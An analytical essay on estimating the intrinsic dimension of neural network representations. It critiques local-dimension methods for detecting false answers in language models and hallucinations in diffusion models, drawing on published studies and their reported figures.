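An estimate can rise while the dimension stays the same. For example, suppose 1,000 points are scattered at random over a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. The strip is a thin rectangle, so its true dimension is 2. A typical point's nearest neighbour is about 0.0005 away along the strip, five times the strip's width. Sideways differences hardly affect distances of that size, so TwoNN returns about 1.

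Suppose a layer then multiplies the width by 10,000 and leaves the length unchanged. This map is linear, with L = 10,000. The points now fill a square, their nearest neighbours lie in all directions, and TwoNN returns about 2. The layer has enlarged an existing dimension enough for the estimator to detect it, without adding a new one.

A larger sample would have revealed the width. The original strip would need about 250,000 points for the nearest neighbour to be a tenth of the width away. In higher dimensions, adding points quickly becomes impractical, because halving the distance between neighbours takes 2^d times as many points, or about 17 million times as many when d is 24.

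The brightness experiment of Ansuini and colleagues is a version of the strip with real data, stretched along the direction of brightness.

### Underestimation in high dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer also tested the estimators on samples of 5,000 points from solid balls of known dimension. The estimates were too low in high dimensions, and the error grew drastically as the dimension increased. In *The intrinsic dimensionality of spectro-polarimetric data*, the estimate for pure noise in 230 dimensions was about a third of the true value.

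Underestimation can produce a false rise only if the shape of the cloud also changes between layers, as it does in the strip. For points spread evenly through a ball, a higher dimension still gives a higher estimate, so the curve would fall if the dimension fell.

Work on corrected estimators supports this. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) offset much of the shortfall by comparing the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated samples of known dimension. Their corrected estimates still rose and fell across the layers of four image classifiers.

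The height of the peak was much less certain. The version of the method that matches both the average angle between neighbours and the spread of the angles gave estimates of 17–37 dimensions at the peak layers, while the version that matches only the spread gave 115–248. Part of the difference may come from vectors of unequal length. In a simulation with a true dimension of 70, the first version returned 22.8 when the vectors varied in length and 71.9 after Huang and colleagues removed that variation.

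### Attention and tokens

Self-attention, the operation through which the positions in a transformer exchange information, weights each position by products of vectors computed from the input. Its output can change ever faster as the inputs grow, so no single L covers all inputs. Schulte and Rügamer point out that self-attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, and they offer to restrict their result to such sets. The restriction matters little, because the proof uses only small balls around each point, and most current language models rescale their hidden states before attention, which keeps the inputs bounded.

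The theorem doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, such as those that Wang and colleagues measured, because the choice of sub-networks for a token can switch abruptly. But a layer is still Lipschitz within each region where the choice stays the same, so the argument holds away from the boundaries between regions.

The theorem covers a layer's complete output, which Ansuini and colleagues measured in image classifiers. A more serious gap is that across-prompt studies of language models keep only the last token's hidden state. That state depends on every token's state at the previous layer, so the theorem does not rule out a rise in the last token's dimension from one layer to the next.

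In vision transformers, Schulte and Rügamer measured a summary token that starts as the same vector for every picture. Its dimension is therefore zero at the input and becomes positive once the token contains information from the picture. A single token's dimension can never exceed that of the whole input, but it can increase between layers up to that limit. The Lipschitz argument is therefore strong for image classifiers and much weaker for last-token profiles.

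For language models, however, Schulte and Rügamer make a separate argument. A vocabulary is finite, so one could in principle list all possible prompts. Each prompt has some fixed probability c, and the probability P(r) inside a ball of radius r around its hidden state is at least c, however small r is. As r shrinks toward zero, log r grows in size without limit while log P(r) stays between log c and zero, so log P(r) / log r tends to zero. The true ID of a language model is therefore zero at every layer.

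The lemma correctly shows that the definition based on shrinking balls is useless for text, but an estimate at a larger radius may still describe how the hidden states are arranged. Stored images are also finite, since each pixel takes one of a limited number of values. Schulte and Rügamer exempt images because pixels approximate continuous light, whereas nothing lies between one token and the next. That distinction is reasonable, but it is an interpretation, not a mathematical result.

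*Intrinsic dimension estimation for discrete metrics* (2022) avoids the problem with a different definition of dimension, based on counting points on a lattice instead of measuring volumes. The analyst chooses the scale explicitly, and discrete data such as DNA sequences can have a dimension above zero. The method does not apply directly to hidden states, which do not lie on a lattice, but it shows that discreteness alone does not make dimension meaningless.

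### What moves the curves

If the curves do not track the true dimension, something else must explain their consistent shape. To find out what, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and examined the distances between last-token hidden states. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts.

The distances grew by similar amounts rather than in similar proportions, so their ratios changed. Doubling every distance would have left the ratios, and therefore the estimate, unchanged. But suppose a point's two nearest neighbours move from distances of 1.0 and 1.1 to 2.0 and 2.1. The ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05, and the estimate at that point, 1/log μ, rises from 10.5 to 20.5. In later layers the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, so the ratios rose again and the estimates fell.

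*Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (Capelli, 2026) gives a formula for the strength of this effect in noisy data. Small independent variation spread over many directions adds nearly the same amount c to every squared distance r², which multiplies the measured dimension by about 1 + c/r². The estimate therefore doubles when c equals r². A language model could similarly raise the estimate for its hidden states by adding context specific to each prompt, which is roughly the process Schulte and Rügamer suggest.

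They rule out two other explanations:

- **Ambient dimension.** Points in wider spaces tend to be more evenly separated, but the hidden states in all three language models have 4,096 coordinates at every layer. In the image classifiers, width and estimated ID followed different curves. In a simulation with a true dimension of 50, changing the ambient dimension barely affected the estimates.
- **Cosine similarity.** Hidden states might point in increasingly different directions as they absorb different contexts. But their average cosine similarity stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

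The norm (length) of the hidden states is a better candidate. In the language models and vision transformers, it grew from layer to layer, closely tracking the distances between neighbours. But growth in length cannot be the whole explanation, because enlarging the cloud evenly leaves every ratio of distances unchanged. The cloud would have to expand more in some directions than in others. In the older image classifiers, the estimates also rose and fell even though the vectors tended to get shorter with depth.

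Schulte and Rügamer measure this with the entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum. Each eigenvalue gives the variance of the hidden states along one principal direction. Dividing each by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the entropy is

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The exponential of S is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. In the thin strip, nearly all the variance lies along the length, so S is almost 0 and its exponential is almost 1. In the square, each of the two directions has half the variance, so S is log 2 and its exponential is 2. Entropy therefore changes just as the TwoNN estimate does in this example, even though the strip and the square are both two-dimensional.

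The entropy curves closely resembled the ID curves across the layers of language models, image classifiers and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that ID profiles reflect how variance is distributed over linear directions. This fits the strip well. But many quantities could peak in the middle of a network, so the curves' resemblance doesn't show that one explains the other.

Ansuini and colleagues generated a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the hidden states in the last hidden layer of VGG-16. Both sets of points had the same eigenvalues, and therefore the same entropy, but TwoNN gave a far higher estimate for the Gaussian cloud. The estimate for the real hidden states must therefore also depend on curvature or some other structure that the covariance doesn't capture.

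*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) compares language models of different sizes and finds that the number of principal components grows linearly with the ambient dimension. The TwoNN estimate also grew linearly for shuffled text, but showed no significant linear relationship with ambient dimension for coherent text. This is weaker evidence than the Gaussian comparison because it relies on counting components rather than computing entropy, but it suggests that nearest-neighbour estimates and linear measures can also diverge on ordinary language.

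Spectral measures also have biases of their own. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, study the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², another count of the directions that share the variance. For P inputs, Q coordinates and a true value γ, they find that the usual estimate is approximately

1 / (1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ)

With 4,096 coordinates and a true value of 100, this gives about 82 for 500 prompts and 96 for 5,000. Comparisons that use a spectral measure instead of ID therefore still need samples of equal size.

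### Dimension at a chosen scale

Defenders of ID estimates can reply that the estimates are meant to describe data at a practical scale, not in the limit of infinitely small distances. Facco and colleagues took this view when they introduced TwoNN. In principle, the atoms of a large molecule can move in a huge number of independent directions, but most of these movements are tiny. Facco and colleagues call the full count "clearly irrelevant for practical purposes" and want the number of "soft" directions, in which the molecule moves appreciably. On this view, 1 is the right estimate for the strip, because at the distance between neighbours the strip is effectively a line.

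*Dimension Estimation Using Random Connection Models* (2017) formally defines dimension at a scale ε. Roughly, data are d-dimensional at that scale if doubling ε multiplies the chance that two points lie within ε of each other by 2^d. The Lipschitz argument does not apply to this definition, because a layer that stretches some directions more than others can change the dimension at a fixed scale.

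The weakness of this reply is that every scale could have its own dimension. A reviewer of the paper by Ansuini and colleagues asked how well defined the quantity was, and suggested that real objects have infinitely many dimensions and an "effective" ID that depends on noise and sample size (NeurIPS, 2019). To test whether the estimate depends on scale, Facco and colleagues propose repeating it on smaller and smaller random subsets, which increases the distance between neighbours, and looking for a plateau where it stays the same.

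For a flat two-dimensional sheet with slight noise in 20 other directions, the estimate levelled off at 2 around 1,000 points. It rose with larger samples because neighbouring points were then close enough for the noise to matter. For a set of 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, the estimate levelled off at 13.4 between 300 and 500 points. Ansuini and colleagues also found stable values over a wide range of sample sizes in a version of VGG-16, but they considered the values for the early and intermediate layers probable lower bounds.

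Not all data have a plateau. Capelli simulated a small molecule whose ten heavy atoms have exactly 24 independent directions of movement. The TwoNN estimate kept rising with sample size, from 7.6 with 100 configurations to 15.6 with 200,000. None of these values is a count of anything in particular about the molecule, but extrapolating the trend to an infinite sample gave a result close to the true 24, between 23.5 and 25.3 depending on the formula.

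In a second test, Capelli placed a five-dimensional cube in a space of 100 coordinates and added noise to every coordinate. With moderate noise, the raw estimate of dimension rose from 4.6 at 100 points to 9.5 at 100,000, while a fit that allowed for noise gave 5.06. With twice as much noise, the fit gave about 6 and matched the data poorly, because no range of distances was both large compared with the noise and small compared with the cube.

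The reply is therefore partly right. An estimate at a finite scale can describe real structure, but it counts directions only if it stays steady over a range of scales or follows a trend that the analyst can model. Without such a check, two estimates are comparable only if they come from samples of the same size. Cheng and colleagues partly checked for this by choosing neighbourhood scales at which their estimates had levelled off.

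Even a systematic difference can be hard to interpret. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) averages within-text estimates over 2,244 prompts and finds that shuffling the words raises the ID. Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowers it in across-prompt estimates. Both estimates change when text loses coherence, but they change in opposite directions, so we can't conclude that coherent text is higher- or lower-dimensional than scrambled text in general.

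### Consequences for detecting guesses

Schulte and Rügamer's theorem compares successive layers of one network. A guess detector instead compares recalled and guessed answers at the same layer, and the theorem allows their estimates to differ. If that difference reliably separates the two groups on new questions, it is useful whatever it measures, even if the true dimension is zero for both.

A difference in estimated ID can have several explanations. Suppose that a study finds an ID of 12 for recalled answers and 15 for guesses. The recalled answers might lie on a manifold (a smooth surface) with fewer dimensions. But both groups could also vary along the same directions, with the variance spread more evenly in one group, as it is in the square compared with the strip. Recall might also affect only the length of the hidden states, and variation in length can by itself distort an estimate.

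To claim that the manifolds differ, an experimenter would have to rule out these possibilities. The gap should persist at several scales, with equal numbers of answers in each group, and after all hidden states are rescaled to the same length. Points drawn from a Gaussian with each group's covariance would make a good control, because if they show the same gap, the spread of variance is enough to explain it. The length of the hidden state is also worth testing as a detector by itself, since it takes one line of code and doesn't require finding neighbours.

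## Local dimension of true and false answers in Llama 2

At the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yin and colleagues reported that false answers from Llama 2, a family of open models Meta released in 2023, tended to have a higher local intrinsic dimension (LID) than true ones. This is the main evidence that LID separates true answers from false ones.

Yin and colleagues expected false answers to have a higher LID than true ones. A true answer resembles what a person would have written, so the question and answer together read like ordinary human text, which the researchers assume is well structured and therefore has a low LID. A false answer attaches the model's invention to a question written by a person, and they hypothesize that this mixture of two sources needs more dimensions.

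Every answer in the study, true or false, joins a human question to model text. Mixing can therefore distinguish true answers from false ones only if the model's true answers follow human usage more closely. That is plausible when the false answer is a pure guess, such as Brenda Johnston's birth in Portland. It is much less plausible when the error is a false association, since a model links Barack Obama with Chicago because people so often write about them together. If the hypothesis is right, LID may detect guesses but miss false associations. Yin and colleagues did not sort the errors by type, so their results do not show whether this happens.

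### How the method scores an answer

For each of the 2,000 answers in a data set, Yin and colleagues applied the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) to the last token's hidden state and its 500 nearest neighbours. This step uses no labels, and the neighbours come from both true and false answers. To score the method, they labelled an answer true if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, which is an imperfect test of truth.

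To choose a layer, Yin and colleagues added up the LIDs of all the answers at each layer and used the layer immediately after the one with the highest total. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the total rose and then fell with depth, and detection accuracy followed a similar curve one or two layers later. They suggest that the model first gathers the relevant information and then needs another layer or so to turn it into a sign of truth, but they did not test this. The rule needs no labels, but they noticed the delay in the same data sets on which they report their scores, so those scores may be slightly too high.

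The last step corrects for distance, because the MLE assumes a flat surface with even density, and this assumption becomes less accurate as the neighbourhood grows. Gomtsyan, Mokrov and colleagues (2019) describe the correction in *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*. They compute the estimate for a range of neighbourhood sizes, plot it against the distance to the farthest neighbour, fit a curve, and read off its value at distance zero. If the estimates were 11, 10 and 9 at distances of 1, 2 and 3, a straight line through them would give a corrected estimate of 12. The full procedure fits a quadratic curve, averages over many random resamples of the data, and gives more weight to neighbourhood sizes at which the estimate is stable.

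The correction can be large. For 1,000 points from a normal distribution in 50 dimensions, Gomtsyan and colleagues estimated a dimension of 27.0 with the plain MLE and 50.0 with the corrected version. Yin and colleagues also tested the estimators on artificial data with 4,096 coordinates. On a noisy sphere with a true dimension of 10, TwoNN gave 13.97, the plain MLE 11.45 and the corrected version 9.64. On a noisy 20-dimensional cloud, however, the corrected version gave 22.36, which was too high.

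### Detection scores

The table gives the AUROC for each method, averaged over the four data sets, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| LID with distance correction | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| LID without correction | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.663 | 0.716 |
| Trained probe | 0.614 | 0.618 |
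| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.540 | 0.576 |

To compute semantic entropy, the strongest competitor on average, Yin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the model's probability was spread over the groups. A model that gives ten different birthdays for the same person has high semantic entropy. Predictive entropy uses the probabilities of the sampled answers without grouping them. LID needs only one answer per question, but also a large collection of other answers to compare it with.

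An AUROC of 0.746 means that a randomly chosen false answer has a higher LID than a randomly chosen true one about three times out of four. If the LIDs of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, their means would be a little less than one standard deviation apart. The groups overlap heavily, so classifying an individual answer by its LID alone would often give the wrong result.

The lead over semantic entropy also depends on the prompt. For TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the data sets in which the model has to answer from its weights, Yin and colleagues repeated the test with five worked examples in the prompt:

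| Data set and model | LID, no examples | Semantic entropy, no examples | LID, five examples | Semantic entropy, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 7B | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.791 | 0.781 |
| HotpotQA, 7B | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.729 | 0.728 |
| TriviaQA, 13B | 0.775 | 0.736 | 0.793 | 0.786 |
| HotpotQA, 13B | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.769 | 0.781 |

LID leads semantic entropy by 0.044 on average without examples in the prompt, but by less than 0.002 with them. Yin and colleagues present this as an advantage of LID, which is less sensitive to the prompt. It could also mean that LID offers almost nothing over semantic entropy once the prompt shows the model what an answer should look like.

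The probe does surprisingly poorly against LID, given that it was trained on labelled examples. Yin and colleagues conclude that LID still works where a direction corresponding to truth is hard to find. But this probe may just have been poorly suited to the task, and probes have done far better in other studies, at least on errors that are guesses.

What LID measures in these answers does not seem to be specific to recall. If high LID were a sign of failed recall, it should work better on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which require recall, than on CoQA and TydiQA-GP, where the model can read the answer in a passage. Instead, it does slightly worse on the data sets that require recall. For the 7B model, the corrected LID averages 0.740 on those data sets and 0.753 on the ones that require reading. For the 13B model, the averages are 0.762 and 0.766.

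The method has also scored lower on newer models. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 0.530 and 0.558 on two of them.

### Dimension of the two groups

Yin and colleagues also estimated one ID for true answers as a group and one for false answers as a group, using samples of 1,000.

| Group | TwoNN | MLE | MLE with correction |
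|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, true | 10.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| TriviaQA, false | 15.5 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| CoQA, true | 16.2 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| CoQA, false | 17.8 | 16.6 | 16.1 |

The false answers have a higher ID than the true ones in both data sets and with all three estimators. The size of the difference varies with the estimator, and on TriviaQA it is 5.4 dimensions with TwoNN but about 3 with the MLE.

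True answers in CoQA have a higher ID than false answers in TriviaQA, again with all three estimators. The type of question evidently affects ID at least as much as the truth of the answer does, and no single cut-off could separate true from false answers in both data sets. This problem is not visible in the AUROCs above, which compare answers within one data set, but it would affect a chatbot that receives every kind of question.

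A larger gap in ID between the true and false groups does not make individual answers easier to classify. With TwoNN, the false group's ID is 53% above the true group's in TriviaQA but only 10% above it in CoQA. With the corrected MLE, the figures are 38% and 15%. Yet the 7B model's AUROCs are almost equal, at 0.771 for TriviaQA and 0.767 for CoQA. Yin and colleagues did not match the groups for the variety of their final words, and that variety alone can change an ID estimate.

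In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues trained the 7B model to follow instructions, using 756 tasks with 200 examples each, and measured it every 300 steps. Over 3,000 steps, its accuracy on TriviaQA and TydiQA-GP improved, and the total LID of its answers tended to rise as well. On TriviaQA, both dipped at steps 600 and 1,800. The total should have fallen as accuracy improved if low LID were a general sign of truth. Training may well have raised the LID of all answers while leaving true ones lower than false ones, so this result is compatible with the finding that true answers have lower LID. But it means that LID scores can only be compared within one version of one model.

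### How local the estimate is

LID is supposed to describe the immediate surroundings of one hidden state. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that too many neighbours would break this condition, and Gomtsyan and colleagues warn that the largest neighbourhood used for the distance correction cannot be very large. Yet when Yin and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, detection kept improving as the neighbourhood grew and was best when the number of neighbours approached the size of the whole data set. The LIDs fell as the neighbourhood grew, staying between about 6 and 30.

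The estimate is hard to interpret as local when every other answer counts as a neighbour. The MLE then compares the distance from an answer to the farthest one in the collection with its distances to all the others, so the result depends heavily on where that answer lies relative to the whole collection.

The estimate can be far from the true dimension. Suppose that 1,000 reference points lie evenly along a line segment of length 1. For a point at the middle of the segment, the MLE with all the reference points as neighbours gives about 1, which is correct. For a point on the same line but 10 units beyond the end of the segment, the distances to the reference points all lie between 10 and 11, so their ratios are close to 1 and the estimate is about 21. All the points lie on one line, so the second estimate is high only because the isolated point is far from the others.

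False answers may have a high LID for the same reason. A guess could leave the model in an unusual state, far from those of most other answers, even if that state has no more directions in which to vary. LID would still be a useful signal, and *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) lists the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the data a model learned from, among its established uses. But a simpler score, such as the distance from the average hidden state, might then work just as well. Yin and colleagues did not include such a score in their comparison.

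About 200 neighbours were enough to match or beat the best entropy method, so a smaller neighbourhood captures much of the signal. But 200 is still a tenth of a collection of 2,000 answers.

The average AUROC fell only slightly when neighbours came from a different data set, which makes the local reading even harder to defend. Yin and colleagues scored the answers from each data set using neighbours from one of the other three. Across the 12 pairings, the AUROC averaged 0.740 and never fell below 0.724, compared with an average of 0.751 for neighbours from the same data set. It rose in three pairings, for example from 0.748 to 0.765 when TriviaQA answers were scored with neighbours from TydiQA-GP instead of TriviaQA.

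This is useful for building a detector, because one collection of reference answers could serve for many kinds of question, but it raises doubt about whether the estimates measure dimension. TriviaQA prompts are short trivia questions, while TydiQA-GP prompts include an encyclopedia passage. Unless the hidden states from the two data sets are well mixed, an answer to one does not lie on the surface formed by answers to the other. Like the isolated point beyond the end of the segment, it is then too far from the reference points for its distances to them to measure the local dimension around it.

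The length of the hidden state could explain why the choice of neighbours matters so little. If false answers tend to have unusually long or short hidden states, their distances to almost any collection of neighbours will be unusual too. Rescaling all hidden states to the same length before computing LID would test this.

### Human answers, model errors and mixtures

To test the mixing hypothesis more directly, Yin and colleagues compared false answers to TriviaQA questions with the reference answers to the same questions. They computed the LID at every token, not just the last, and used a separate set of complete, correct answers as neighbours. The reference answers had a lower average LID throughout. Their LID also dropped sharply near the end, but the false answers' LID did not. Yin and colleagues conclude that this difference is why the last token works best for detection.

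The comparison is between true reference answers written by people and false answers written by the model, so the difference in LID could reflect style. Several reference answers, such as "THE ADMIRABLE CRICHTON", are entirely in capitals, which Llama 2 would rarely use for a whole answer. The choice of neighbours may also favour the reference answers, since the final token of a complete, correct answer is likely to resemble the final tokens of other complete, correct answers. Comparing the model's true answers with its false ones at each position would remove the difference in authorship. The AUROCs do not have this flaw because they compare only answers that the model wrote.

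Other work casts doubt on the premise that human text has a lower dimension than machine-written text. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023), Tulchinskii and colleagues found an average ID of about 9 for human writing in several languages with alphabets, and about 1.5 less for machine-written text. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025), Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues note that this gap shrinks for newer models. They also found average IDs of about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopedic text and up to 10.5 for fiction and opinion. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports that such measures track lexical diversity. These are within-text estimates, which can move in the opposite direction to estimates across prompts, so they do not refute Yin and colleagues. But they do not support the idea that human text is generally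 simpler, and they show that style alone can shift an estimate.

Yin and colleagues then created mixtures on purpose by giving the model the first part of a reference answer and having it write the rest. The table shows their five published examples, with the LID at the last token of each answer.

| Question | Reference answer | Model's own answer | Mixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who played the title role in the Flint films? | James Coburn (4.79) | John Cusack (5.05) | James Garner (6.98) |
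| Who else managed both Aston Villa and Celtic? | DR JOSEF VENGLOS (5.74) | 1970s Celtic manager Jock Stein (6.87) | DR JOSEF SMEDA (7.46) |
| Which vehicle has used the plates SCV 1 to SCV 9? | The Popemobile (6.72) | 007's Aston Martin DB5 (6.70) | The Black Pearl (7.86) |
| Who was the butler in J. M. Barrie's play? | THE ADMIRABLE CRICHTON (5.41) | Jeeves (6.43) | THE ADMIRABLE BERTIEL (7.29) |
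| What did Whitcomb Judson invent? | ZIP fastener (6.47) | The sewing machine (7.49) | ZIP PER1 (9.05) |

The mixed answer has the highest LID in all five cases, as the hypothesis predicts. The difference between the true reference answer and the model's false one is less consistent. It is only 0.26 for the Flint films, and for the Popemobile the true answer is higher by 0.02.

However, all five mixed answers are also false, and some are very odd. "ZIP PER1", which has the highest LID in the table, is not a plausible invention. Pedashenko and colleagues similarly found that in whole texts, disconnected output from weaker models had an extremely high ID. The high LIDs may therefore come from the answers' strangeness rather than their mixed origin.

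True answers that are mixed would help to separate these explanations. For example, the model might continue "James" with "Coburn". A high LID for such answers would support the mixing hypothesis, and a low LID would count against it. An experimenter could also test false answers that are not mixed by having people write them in the style of the references.

### Hallucinated pictures

The idea that invention raises local dimension also appears in research on image generation. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, studied realistic-looking pictures that break the rules of their subject, such as a hand with six fingers. They propose that in these cases the model has added an extra direction of variation, such as the number of fingers.

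A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It generates a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it in small steps. Such a model can be used to estimate LID without neighbours. Sobieski and colleagues add a little random noise to a picture, have the model predict that noise, and average the squared error over 32 attempts.

Under ideal conditions, this error equals a dimension. Suppose the pictures a model can produce form a d-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The model can identify and remove noise that pushes a picture off the surface, because the result is something it would never produce. Noise along the surface cannot be identified this way, since it results in another acceptable picture. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction after scaling, each direction along the surface adds 1 to the expected squared error and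 the other directions add nothing, so the total is d. For a line in three-dimensional space, the model could recover two of the three components of the noise, which leaves an error of 1. The proof assumes very small noise, a fully trained model, and a surface that is nearly flat and evenly populated around the picture.

The estimate therefore describes the set of finished pictures that the model can generate, not the model's layers. Sobieski and colleagues do not examine hidden states or plot an ID profile. They vary the noise level, but that corresponds to a stage in generating a picture rather than to depth in the network.

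In the first test, an annotator labelled 128 generated pictures of hands as correct or hallucinated. The hallucinated hands tended to have a higher LID, and LID separated the two groups better than two other measures of instability. It did much less well on the other data sets, with an AUROC of 0.57 for animal faces, 0.60 for human faces, 0.61 for simple shapes and 0.66 for handwritten digits. One of the other measures, how much a picture changes when the starting noise changes slightly, scored higher on animal faces (0.66) and digits (0.67). The noise level also differed between data sets. For the simple shapes it was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with a proof that assumes very small noise.

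Sobieski and colleagues went further than Yin and colleagues by intervening. Their method, intrinsic quenching, nudges a picture toward lower LID during part of the generation process. Annotators who did not know which method had produced each picture then counted the hallucinations:

| Pictures | Hallucinated, standard method | Hallucinated, with quenching |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 37.3% | 10.2% |
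| Hands | 29.3% | 9.0% |
| Simple shapes | 25.8% | 9.4% |
| Human faces | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Animal faces | 6.9% | 5.9% |

The improvement for animal faces is within the margin of error, but the others are substantial. An intervention is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that acting on the estimate changes the outcome. It does not quite show that dimension is responsible, because Sobieski and colleagues found that quenching also moves pictures toward those to which the model assigns the highest probability, and that alone could remove many errors.

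One of their tests supports this second explanation. They trained a model on points in a plane that form 25 round clusters, and counted a generated point as a hallucination if it fell too far from every cluster. The clusters are two-dimensional, like the plane itself, so there was no extra dimension to remove, but quenching still reduced hallucinations from 20.2% to 8.9%.

Varied content makes it hard for a detector to separate true answers from false ones by ID, because the true answers in CoQA have higher ID than the false answers in TriviaQA. Image generation has much the same problem. On Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose image generator, quenching reduced hallucinated hands from 77.1% to 53.1% in a small test, but Sobieski and colleagues could not find one setting that worked for all kinds of picture. They suspect that a correct hand in front of an elaborate pattern can have the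 same LID as a six-fingered hand on a plain background.

Generated images that copy the training data appear to lie at the other extreme, with an unusually low LID, according to earlier work that Sobieski and colleagues cite. They therefore describe LID as a measure of creativity, with copying at the low end and hallucination at the high end. A low LID for copied images is not much reason to expect a low LID for recalled facts, because a model that copies an image reproduces a whole training example, whereas a model that recalls Obama's birthplace can state it in many sentences it has never seen.

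## A 2026 retest, and the first peak as a guide to the best layer

Two years after Yin and colleagues published their LID method, it did little better than chance on two newer models. Wang and colleagues tested it only as a baseline in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their own method uses intrinsic dimension to choose the layer on which to train a probe, and it works much better.

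### LID on newer models

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on five question sets. SQuAD and PsiLoQA, like CoQA, supply a passage with each question. CoQA, HotpotQA and TriviaQA also appear in the 2024 study, so their AUROCs can be set side by side:

| Data set | Llama 2 7B (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (2026) | Mistral 7B Instruct (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
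| CoQA | 0.767 | 0.506 | 0.527 |
| HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.499 | 0.497 |
| SQuAD | – | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| PsiLoQA | – | 0.599 | 0.645 |

The averages over all five sets are 0.530 for Llama and 0.558 for Mistral. On TriviaQA, where LID had done best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it now scores 0.499, which is no better than chance. Treating low LID as the sign of a false answer would only raise the score to 0.501.

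The two studies differ in several ways:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 7B and 13B, without instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both instruction-tuned |
| Labels | Word overlap with a reference answer | Exact match, then a language model's judgement |
| Answers | A few words long in the published examples | Up to 30 tokens |
| Data | 2,000 answers per set | 7,405 to 10,000 test answers per set |

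The labels are an obvious possible cause. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it scored at least 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference. If the reference is "Queensland" and the model writes "The Great Barrier Reef is located off Queensland", only one of the eight words matches. The usual version of the score is then 0.22, so the correct answer is labeled false. A detector could therefore do well partly by picking out wordy answers.

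In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much such labels matter on the same two models. When they replaced ROUGE with another language model's judgement, many detectors lost much of their apparent accuracy. For example, the average AUROC of effective rank, a linear measure of dimension, fell from 0.765 to 0.638 on Llama and from 0.765 to 0.611 on Mistral. They did not test LID, but its AUROC could well have fallen too.

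I doubt that labels account for the whole drop, though.

Yin and colleagues repeated their test with a model that judged whether the reference answer implied the generated one. The AUROC for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.767 to 0.735 on CoQA and rose from 0.771 to 0.781 on TriviaQA. The gap between the two studies on TriviaQA is about 0.27, which is larger than either of these changes and any fall in average score that Janiak and colleagues found. Scoring the newer models' answers with ROUGE would show how much the labels contribute to the gap, but nobody appears to have done this for LID.

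Extra text after the answer explains only part of LID's weak results. Llama 3.1 often kept writing after it had answered, until it reached the limit of 30 tokens, so the last token could belong to a repetition or an aside. Wang and colleagues also ran every detector on answers cut off after the first sentence. On Llama, this raised the score of semantic entropy from 0.531 to 0.749 and that of EigenScore, which measures how widely the hidden states of several answers to one question spread, from 0.550 to 0.776. LID's score rose only to 0.584 on Llama and 0.563 on Mistral.

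The choice of layer probably accounts for some of the drop. Both studies used the layer after the one with the highest total LID, which in Llama 2 was a middle layer. The newer models often have another ID peak near the output, usually the higher one, so the same rule may lead to one of the last layers. Wang and colleagues report a relatively large gap in AUROC between the layer chosen for LID and the best layer.

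Instruction tuning is one of two differences that remain untested. Yin and colleagues mention similar preliminary observations on the original Llama and on OPT, but those models were not instruction-tuned either. They also tuned Llama 2 themselves, but did not report whether LID still separated true answers from false ones afterwards. Wang and colleagues used an untuned Llama 3.1 8B to compare ways of choosing a layer, but they give no LID score for it.

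The other is the size of the neighbourhood. In 2024, LID worked best with neighbourhoods that included most of the collection, and the 500 neighbours used then would be only about 5% of 10,000 answers. The 2026 paper does not report the number of neighbours or whether it corrected for distance, although the correction made little difference in 2024.

A second group got scores near chance. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, computed LID for nine models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.58, even though they used whichever direction, high or low LID, scored better for each model. Three of the nine were GPT-2 models, which have no instruction tuning, so tuning cannot be the only reason for low scores.

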